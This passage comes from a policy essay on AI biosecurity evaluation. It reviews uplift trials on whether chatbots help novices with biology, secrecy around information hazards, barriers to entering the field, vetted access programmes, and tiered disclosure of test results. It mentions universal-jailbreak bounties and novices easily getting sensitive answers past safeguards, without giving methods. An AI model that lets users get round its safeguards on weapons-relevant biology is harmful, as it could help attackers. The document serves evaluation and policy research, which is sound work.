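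None of the citations met this standard. The best were statements from Anthropic, which had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours. The company wrote that models without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become serious within two to three years. 1a3orn called this "more than zero evidence" but pointed out that no outsider could see the data. Readers did not know what "small" meant, or whether the experts had spent a similar time searching for the same information online. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic declined to comment further on its findings.

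The rest of the evidence was mostly one classroom experiment. Three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, and the researchers concluded that the chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the experiment could not show what the chatbots had added. Another study also had no internet-only group, and its researchers agreed in the discussion that their results did not show that current open models raised the risk, though they stood by their argument about future models.

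1a3orn also overstated the opposing case by describing the policy paper as arguing for a ban. The paper said in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were too risky. It asked developers to assess each model and to be willing to keep one closed.

In an academic review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) later made a similar complaint. They found four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Two, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, compared chatbots with the internet and found no statistically significant benefit. In the third, Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for Claude 3, but Peppin and colleagues could not find the number of participants, their expertise or whether the effect was significant. The fourth was the classroom experiment. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the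 four studies, so they were less independent of each other than they looked.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about the models of the time. They also wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible, and called for studies of the whole chain of steps from intention to release. Some of them work for Cohere and Mistral, two AI developers that would bear the cost of stricter rules.

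The main reply to 1a3orn was that some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. A SecureBio employee wrote in the discussion that researchers in the field base their views partly on things they can't share. A realistic account of how an untrained person could make a pandemic virus, for example, might lead someone to try. But the employee conceded that a person can misinterpret a secret example as easily as a public one, and that no one can then point out the mistake.

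The counterargument was that an organisation seeking laws based on secret evidence has to be beyond reproach in everything it does show. It should state what evidence would prove it wrong and invite trusted critics to work with it for pay. The SecureBio employee answered that democracies already legislate on classified threats, as they do with nuclear secrets and spying. Another participant cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, where secret evidence had supported a policy and turned out to be false.

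The comparison with classified threats supports acting on secret evidence that someone accountable has checked, but gives little support to taking an organisation's word for it. When an intelligence agency asks for a law, elected officials with clearance can usually question the agency and read the files. In 2023, no comparable body had the authority to examine what a nonprofit or an AI company knew about biology.

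The SecureBio employee also broke the argument for restricting open models into four steps, only the first of which drew on secret, hazardous information. That step is that models without safeguards will soon provide hard-to-find information that removes a real obstacle. The employee thought researchers could test even this claim reasonably safely with better experiments. The other steps are that developers may be able to build safeguards that work, that anyone can easily strip these from an open model, and that making developers liable for misuse would encourage them to be careful.

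### A trial with a harmless virus

The largest such experiment so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received training only in safety.

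The participants' tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a common gene-delivery virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. They also had to measure RNA and pass a test of basic pipetting. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

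Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%).

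The AI group also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no effect and some harm, but a threefold improvement is unlikely.

The trial was less informative than planned because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. With the completion rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

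A reader can use these figures to apply Bayes' rule to a real result. A trial like this would find nothing significant 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds of success, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The likelihood ratio is about 0.67, so a reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely would now give the doubling a 40% chance. If the choice were instead between a tripling and no effect, the chance of a tripling would fall from 50% to about 22%. This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant. The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, which counts a little more against a large effect.

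Readers can do this because Hong and colleagues published the design, the completion rates and the weaknesses. They registered their main measure before the trial began. They also disclosed that they had changed the threshold for success in virus production after the trial but before they knew who was in which group. An advisory board that included virology and national security experts considered the risks of publication and authorised it. Two funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board.

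### What forecasters learned from the result

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median prediction that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

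The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. The median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

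The estimates were also much closer together in the second survey. The trial may explain only part of this, because the forecasters had seen each other's predictions, which tends to make answers converge. When the researchers asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. So they thought a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker has to do much more than the trial tested.

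### Larger effects on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when people worked only at a computer. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one task each, either with or without AI.

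Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, though that comparison is weaker because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full ability. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

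Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the public questions online, so the researchers stopped using one public test early. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

The two studies have compatible results because the studies tested different abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. Several smaller trials fit this pattern, though most are too small to provide much evidence. The table includes two laboratory trials from 2025 that are among the studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). It also includes a November 2026 trial by Reflection, the company that makes the Beam model.

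| Trial | Participants | Kind of task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | AI group did somewhat better; too small to be conclusive |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
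| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number of novices | Written plan | No significant difference |

Unlike the other trials, Reflection's tested whether releasing Beam would add to the danger that was already there. It compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. External specialists helped write a rubric of 14 things a workable plan should contain, but no one tried the plans in a laboratory.

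The effect was larger in Anthropic's own planning trial for Claude Opus 4. People with only the internet scored 25%. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high, which works out to about 63%, and people with the weaker Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. In 2026 Anthropic also reported a significant benefit for biologists with doctorates, who scored 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Outsiders can check the work of Hong and colleagues more closely than they can check Anthropic's grading in either trial.

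### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people read the Active Site trial as proof that the need for practical skill protects the public. Biologists call this skill tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and can't easily get from text. Participants' views gave this reading some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). A team from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to study the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, a problem a model could solve without any lab work.

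The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the laboratory work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If all 12 who finished were among these 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, about double the earlier figure.

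Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful or able than the others, which would make 41% too high for novices in general. But the transcripts contained consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, their colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. That claim is harder to check than the count of DNA pieces, because an outsider would need to know which route they mean, and they have good reason not to describe it in detail.

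### Whether secrecy explains the remaining doubt

Most of the remaining doubt about novices comes from the limits of the evidence itself. Releasing company files would not raise the number of people who finished the Active Site trial or show how the participants would have done with 2026 models. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and new trials would be needed to find out how much those steps matter.

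Money was a smaller obstacle to the trial than time and staff. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology benchmark that SecureBio helped build and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything useful. He also warns that trials may understate the danger, because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well.

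Secrecy accounts for a smaller part of the doubt about novices, but it affects some of the most important claims. In 2023, Anthropic forecast serious risk within two to three years. Its later decisions are consistent with that forecast, since in 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help with weapons. But those decisions rested partly on private tests, so they do not independently confirm the forecast. Publishing just the missing range of scores for the Opus 4 planning trial would make its result easier to interpret.

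Using the trial's raw records, Rodriguez and colleagues confirmed its main result but changed the likely reason for it, and therefore the forecast for newer models. The records showed that people counted as choosing correctly had gone on to use the wrong DNA, which a reader could not have discovered from the summary alone. Summaries of private trials may contain similar errors that no one outside the company can find.

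Secrecy will probably matter more as the dispute moves from novices to experts. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists, although they are closer than novices to being able to cause harm. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Active Site could publish so much because it used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. A harmless substitute will be harder to find for testing whether AI can help a team of specialists design a new weapon, and a convincing demonstration would itself be hazardous to publish.

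## How secrecy affects who can enter the field

Trials with trained biologists would need more people who understand both laboratory work and AI testing. Newcomers have to find out what the open problems are, decide whether the field matters, practise, and convince an employer that they are competent. Secrecy can stop them at any of these points. Most of the testimony about this comes from biosecurity, where newcomers faced the problem before AI evaluation existed. Much of it comes from the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

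### Learning what the open problems are

The most detailed complaint is a 2023 post on the EA movement's forum, *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* The author, a biosecurity researcher, wrote that even senior people disagree about what counts as an information hazard, so juniors have no settled rule to learn. Explaining why a topic is off limits can also spread the hazard. According to the author, newcomers could not easily learn the reasoning in private either, because Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, controlled essentially all of the movement's recruitment into biosecurity, and its staff were especially cautious and very short of time.

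The author took some risk by criticising Open Philanthropy while it was funding their research. But the post describes only one movement in 2023, and universities, health agencies and armed forces also train people in biosecurity without needing a grantmaker's permission.

A researcher who commented on the draft said that some junior people fixated on a "gospel" of a few approved projects. People kept asking the researcher whether they would work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, although there were many other defensive projects.

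Some senior people describe the same difficulty. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts and published eleven of their replies on information hazards in *Anonymous answers*. One expert said that, when starting out, even defining the problem was surprisingly hard because colleagues would not spell it out. Another said that people can't set priorities without a detailed picture of what their job is for, and that this gets much worse one or two levels below senior staff. This expert found the effect demoralising and said it creates unhealthy status hierarchies, much stronger than in the movement's other areas of work.

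All eleven experts were mid-career or senior, so their accounts of junior colleagues are second-hand, and the sample included nobody who had given up on the field. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established. Such people gain most from a status hierarchy, so their complaints about it are more credible.

Tessa Alexanian and Chris Bakerlee, both experienced in the field, had already written guidance on information hazards for reading groups and new entrants, because they thought newcomers were the most likely to feel stuck, intimidated or forced to defer. Replying to the 2023 post, Alexanian acknowledged that some colleagues thought so much talk of caution would attract attention to the danger, while others thought the guidance encouraged too much secrecy. The post's author wanted the guidance to cover more situations, such as what someone can safely put in a blog post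 or ask a chatbot, and also suggested a hotline for such questions and a closed online forum.

### Deciding whether the field matters

Another reply came from someone who runs a local EA group. Members, including some biologists and engineers who would have suited the field, could easily build a case that biological threats were not very important, and then chose other work. Neither they nor the organiser could see the threat models that worried the specialists. The organiser saw three options: ask members to defer to the specialists, write a safe summary that hints at credible threats, or accept that fewer people would join. A respondent doubted that a safe summary was feasible, because one detailed enough to convince members would probably not be worth the risk.

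This kind of loss affects the field's opinions as well as its size. If people with doubts leave and people willing to take the danger on trust stay, the field will look more united than the evidence justifies. Most fields attract people who already think the subject is important, but outsiders can usually check the evidence. When the evidence is secret, they can't, and the number of worried specialists partly reflects who was willing to join without seeing it.

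People already in the field also struggle to persuade others. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion, and replacing them about every five years would cost about $8 billion a year. To justify this spending, advocates would need to explain how a pandemic could be far worse than any natural one and why ordinary masks would not be enough. A professor at a leading university, who was broadly sympathetic to the movement's ideas, said they could not understand how its members expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature.

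One respondent thought this problem was much smaller than it looked. Natural pandemics justify stockpiling basic equipment, and laboratory accidents justify developing better equipment, so advocates rarely need to mention deliberate attacks. The author, who had started working on protective equipment by deferring to others, wondered whether the topic had just been an unlucky choice.

AI evaluators can't point to natural outbreaks to justify testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon, because the test is about deliberate misuse. But they can explain the general threat model without giving the technical steps, as Anthropic does when it describes the possible attackers as a science graduate or a well-funded team.

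### Why computer security can teach in the open

Beginners in computer security learn by attacking practice systems, reading detailed accounts of how other people found flaws, and then looking for new ones. After the maintainers have had time to issue a fix, the finder publishes an account of the flaw, which teaches other beginners and helps the finder get hired. The threat of publication gives companies a reason to fix their products promptly. Someone trained in this culture may find secrecy in biosecurity suspicious, since computer companies have used secrecy to hide their mistakes.

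This culture works because people can repair software. No one can patch the human immune system, and a vaccine or treatment can take years to develop and distribute. Until then, a published weakness helps attackers more than defenders. Practice is also more dangerous in biology. A student can attack a copy of a program on a laptop without hurting anyone, but confirming a suspected biological weakness could mean making the dangerous organism.

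The contrast is weaker for some topics in both fields. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 will take years to deal with, so computer security may need some of biology's caution about them. In biosecurity, people can discuss many topics freely, such as air filtration, protective equipment and laboratory rules.

Governments also withhold biosecurity information from some of the people who help prevent attacks. One expert told 80,000 Hours that companies that make DNA to order have to judge whether a requested sequence could be part of a weapon, but governments share with them only some of the sequences they suspect are dangerous. The expert thought it made no sense to treat the people who check these orders as untrusted outsiders. If these screeners can't get the full list, a student who wants to design a better screening test has even less chance of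 seeing it.

### Practising on realistic tests

A newcomer can't practise on a developer's private test questions, and the developer's most capable models often refuse requests that evaluators need to make. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI expanded programmes that relax these restrictions for people and organisations they have vetted. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that defenders should have broad access to advanced hacking abilities, with more for those who have earned more trust. The companies therefore decide who gets to practise. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

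Individuals don't face a very high barrier to defensive work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, reorganised in October 2026, requires independent researchers to have a paid account, provide a government photo ID and describe their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and approved researchers can use its strongest public models for tasks such as analysing malware. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, requires individuals to be at least 18, prove their identity, pay for a subscription and own a physical security key. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported that, under an earlier version of Anthropic's programme, Claude blocked the writer's security research in the morning and Anthropic approved the writer that afternoon. One quick approval doesn't show how applicants without a track record fare.

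Neither company lets individuals apply for access to offensive work.

| Programme | What an individual can apply for | What only organisations or laboratories can apply for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Defensive work, including checking suspected flaws | Writing exploits, authorised attacks, tests of critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models | Writing exploits, specialised hacking models, fewer refusals on the newest models |
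| OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* | No individual route | A specialised biology model |
| OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* | No individual route | More detailed answers on biology that could also serve harmful purposes |

Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, so this ability is important for evaluators to understand. To practise it with the best models, a newcomer has to join an organisation that already qualifies. Starting a company would not help quickly, because a small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent client reference or similar proof. Anthropic aims to decide on such applications in two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

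Biologists depend even more on their institutions. OpenAI offers its special access programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, which apply through their account representative. The company admits that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. Access to GPT-Rosalind is somewhat broader. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations anywhere can apply and that academic laboratories at American universities have a separate route.

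In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year. Only the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution could register and add members, so a student needed a willing supervisor. Biologists and chemists could use only the weaker Opus models, because the more capable Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company was working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models and had enrolled the first participants. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, that kind of access was by invitation only in September.

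Undisclosed restrictions are worse for a beginner than a visible refusal. A beginner who gets a low score from a model with hidden limits can't tell whether the model is weak, the elicitation was poor or the developer has interfered. In June 2026, Anthropic walked back covert limits on what Fable 5 could do after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

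### Showing competence when the work is private

In computer security, public work counts as a credential even for the restricted programmes. A testing firm can qualify for the middle level of Anthropic's programme with a recent credit in the CVE catalogue. Anyone can earn one by finding and reporting a flaw in a widely used program, without a degree or an employer and whatever their nationality.

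The nearest equivalent in AI and biology is a bounty for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that makes a model answer a set of questions its safeguards should block. OpenAI ran a biology round in July 2025 and asked applicants for their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. It ran another in April 2026, offering $25,000 for a prompt that worked on five biology questions. In July 2026 it turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has run a similar bounty by invitation and encouraged applications from experienced testers or people with demonstrated expertise in jailbreaks.

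Participants in OpenAI's bounties must sign a confidentiality agreement, which in the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. This is reasonable, since a working jailbreak for biology questions is dangerous while the model remains in use. But people need a track record to get in, and their work in the program adds little to the record they can show anyone else. OpenAI learns who is good and invites people from a vetted list of trusted testers. Testers on that list have a reputation with OpenAI that is hard to take to another employer.

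Developers could reduce this problem without publishing the jailbreaks. They could confirm that a named person succeeded, or let participants describe their general method once the jailbreak no longer works on any model in use.

### Finding a mentor who can speak freely

Good mentors could tell newcomers much of what they can't read, but mentors have to follow the same secrecy rules. One expert gave 80,000 Hours three questions to ask before sharing sensitive information: whether sharing it is necessary to inspire action, whether the other person has the power to act, and whether that person is discreet. These are sensible questions, but a student will usually fail the second, and a mentor can't answer the third about someone they have just met. People who apply these tests will mostly share information with those who already have influence.

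Even mentors who think the field is too secretive may keep quiet. The expert who complained about status hierarchies was often unimpressed by the secrets colleagues shared, but still kept them to be cooperative and trustworthy. Confidentiality agreements have a similar effect in AI. The METR staff who studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models saw evidence they could not publish, so they can't use it to teach outsiders how to interpret such data.

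Personal contacts matter more when so little is written down. Another of the experts had met many early-career researchers outside the EA movement who worried that someone might misuse their research. Some did not know that anyone worked on the problem, and others had trouble entering the field because they did not know the right people. The expert thought the field lost useful knowledge from engineering, social science and security as well as biology as a result.

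### Clearances and nationality

Government institutes can show classified intelligence only to evaluators who have passed security vetting. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, advertised for a biologist to lead its chemical and biological evaluations. Applicants had to be US citizens and already hold a top-secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence. People can get such a clearance only if a government body sponsors them. Newcomers would not expect to be hired to lead a team, but the requirement also excludes experienced scientists from universities and nonprofits who have never done classified work.

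British employers have asked for less experience. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models* at every level of seniority. AISI often encourages applicants of any nationality, but for this post it could accept only people able to pass Developed Vetting, a high level of British clearance "largely restricted to UK nationals". In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, required applicants for a research post in offensive security to be eligible for the clearance, though they did not need to hold it already. The clearance requirement therefore excluded most foreign experts from both jobs, even though British graduates could apply.

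AISI's 2026 call for chemists, biologists and AI specialists, *Expression of Interest*, is open to people at a range of levels, but they must pass UK vetting before the institute can appoint them.

Vetting rules may make posts harder to fill, but the available evidence doesn't establish this. For a post testing models' hacking abilities, CAISI used a faster hiring procedure meant for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". Higher pay at AI companies could cause such a shortage as easily as clearance rules could. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has also at times listed the chemical and biological team as not hiring, which shuts out even fully cleared applicants.

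Scientists from countries without such an institute have fewer options. In 2025, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs ran a three-month biosecurity fellowship for early-career scientists from 20 countries in the Global South, with online workshops and a visit to Geneva. The fellowship covered diplomacy and the treaty against biological weapons, but not how to test AI models.

### How much of the barrier is due to secrecy

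No published study seems to have measured how many people secrecy keeps out of biosecurity or AI evaluation. A study could follow everyone who finishes an introductory course and ask those who leave the field why. Until someone does this, the testimony can show that secrecy discourages some people, but not how many.

In a post written before the Covid-19 pandemic, Crawford and colleagues argued that secrecy contributes to the shortage of talent by making information, funding and mentors harder to find. They gave a hypothetical example of a graduate put off by the lack of discussion. Their real example was about regulation. Some laboratories had given up valuable research on pathogens because safety rules made it slower and more expensive, which left fewer places to train.

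Gregory Lewis replied that biosecurity is hard to enter mainly because it is a mature field. He had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, but still had less experience than most people at the expert meetings he attended. When he or his colleagues had a good idea, they sometimes found that others were already working on it. Laboratory research is expensive, and a policy idea makes no progress until its supporters persuade scientists, companies and officials. He advised newcomers to build knowledge, contacts and credibility first.

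One of the post's authors found this alienating. They had a bachelor's degree in a biology-related subject and worked on biological risk as a hobby alongside a job in analysis. They accepted that Lewis was partly right, but said many people who cut discussions short this way seemed to know more about information hazards than about biology.

Lewis's explanation probably applies less to AI evaluation. The methods are only a few years old, so newcomers compete with fewer people who have decades of relevant experience, and a good programmer can learn to run a benchmark without a laboratory. But anyone who wants to run an uplift study like Active Site's faces the same laboratory costs.

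Hiring figures give a rough indication of whether beginners can enter the field. In 2025, the job board run by 80,000 Hours listed 287 biosecurity roles, and 113 of them were for people with at most four years' experience. Employers are willing to advertise for juniors, although competition may lead them to hire people with more experience than they asked for. Some training programmes also have high entry requirements. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship requires a graduate degree, enrolment in a doctoral programme or at least three years of relevant work. A field without secrets could have the same rule, because small organisations need people who can contribute immediately.

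People in AI safety discuss most problems openly, and students have entered the field in large numbers. But AI safety also differs from biosecurity in that a student with a laptop can do useful AI research, and AI companies pay very well. We therefore can't use AI safety's faster growth to estimate how fast biosecurity would grow if its experts talked more openly.

Even experts who want more openness don't attribute all of the secrecy to information hazards. In a reply to the 2023 forum post, a grantmaker at the foundation Effective Giving gave other reasons why the foundation published so little, including the time it takes to write things up, relations with donors and public relations. The grantmaker thought these would be easier to overcome than information hazards. Newcomers could therefore learn much more without anyone releasing hazardous information.

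### The case for selecting cautious people

Some experts want the field to stay fairly small. One told 80,000 Hours that biosecurity needs more experts but should never become a "populous movement". This expert worried mainly about attention hazards, and said public concern about biological attacks could inspire more people to attempt them. The expert compared this to the early 1940s, when the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was among the most closely guarded secrets. Another expert complained about colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it.

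The unilateralist's curse is an argument for limiting how many people enter the field. In the earlier example from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model, each person had a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to publish something harmful. If ten such people decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82.5%. A field that admits people without checking their judgement would therefore eventually leak its most harmful secrets.

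Training can also reduce the risk. Suppose newcomers learn to consult an experienced colleague before they publish, and this cuts each person's chance of a mistake to 2%. The chance that at least one of ten people mistakenly publishes is then 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, about the same as for one untrained person. The 2% is invented, and the model assumes that people make mistakes independently, but the example shows that a field can grow without becoming much more dangerous if newcomers learn good habits. Lewis invited people to run doubtful cases past him for this reason.

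The usual entry requirements, such as a particular nationality, a university post or a friend in the field, are also poor evidence that someone will keep a dangerous secret. Security vetting examines this more directly, and a company that records what verified users do with its models can catch misuse that an interview would miss. An organisation could also test applicants' caution by giving them a fictional hazard to handle and seeing whom they tell.

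Most importantly, the argument applies only to people who will handle hazardous information. It is no reason to keep newcomers away from work on statistics, human baselines, reporting standards or software, which make up much of an evaluator's job.

### What newcomers can do with public material

Newcomers can already do some useful work without anyone's permission. A careful student could have found the human scores that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti added to Google DeepMind's results, and 1a3orn needed no credentials to check a policy paper's citations. This work also leaves a public record that employers can read.

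People who want to run tests themselves can use public benchmarks and models that anyone can download. They can learn to vary the prompts, measure the margin of error and find out how much a score rises with extra effort. In computer security, they can practise on flaws that already have a fix. In biology, they can study harmless substitutes, as Active Site did, although they would still need a laboratory and proper supervision.

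Public material is less useful for learning to judge the newest models. Most public biology benchmarks are now too easy for them, so a newcomer who practises on these benchmarks learns sound methods but sees few of the hard cases that evaluators now argue about. Developers could help by publishing private test questions they no longer use, after removing any that would help someone make a weapon. Newcomers could then practise on the kind of test that professionals use.

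## Sorting evaluation details by hazard: tiered disclosure

Before a developer publishes its retired test questions, someone has to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Tiered disclosure applies this sorting to everything the developer knows about an evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, is the AI industry's own proposal for biology tests. It presents the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies after discussions with experts.

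### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

An asterisk marks an item whose tier can change with the result of the test.

| Tier | Audience | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; outline of methods; methods for public benchmarks; profile of participants; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
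| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and go-betweens | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis\*; elicitation methods\* |
| Private | Those who must act on the information, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

The public tier covers a fair amount. The Forum wants developers to publish one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus blacked out. It also wants them to report the model's accuracy, the level of risk before and after safeguards, and human scores where people took part. The Forum thinks publishing human scores would probably not add to the danger, which is another reason to doubt that hazard explains the missing baselines in Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini.

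Anthropic can include the general threat model in the public tier by saying that it worries about a science graduate making a known weapon. A step-by-step account of what that person would do belongs in the second tier, or mostly in the third if the possible harm is very large.

The Forum also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or sharing them only within trusted networks. Yet Active Site published the design of its laboratory trial, which the Forum helped fund. Participants in that trial worked with a harmless virus. The right tier therefore depends on a study's materials as well as its type.

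The Forum sorts details by hazard, but it also gives commercial reasons for keeping custom-built benchmarks out of the public tier and for keeping training data in the private tier.

### The precautionary default and the dispute over elicitation

Under the Forum's default, an item goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The threshold is high because a developer can't take back what it has published. The drawback is that disagreement among experts can keep an item from the public even if many of them want to publish it.

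The Frontier Model Forum says in a footnote that many experts wanted elicitation methods, which it calls "model enhancements", to be public, but that there was not enough consensus to put them in the first tier. Publishing these methods helps readers interpret a score and lets other researchers reproduce it, but it could also draw attention to dangerous abilities and help people misuse the model.

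As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers publish the number of hours they spent and their general approach, such as giving the model tools, and share the rest only with trusted people. But its table puts even "high-level" enhancements in the second tier, so a developer could cite the Forum to support publishing nothing.

Under the STREAM reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer has to describe its prompts, tools, sampling methods and limits on computing time, and may leave out only the sensitive parts.

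Caution is probably a minor reason why AI reports omit test settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results, many on harmless subjects such as mathematics and programming. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same test, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers almost none. Biology reports may therefore omit settings more out of habit than because publishing them would be dangerous.

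### When the result decides the tier

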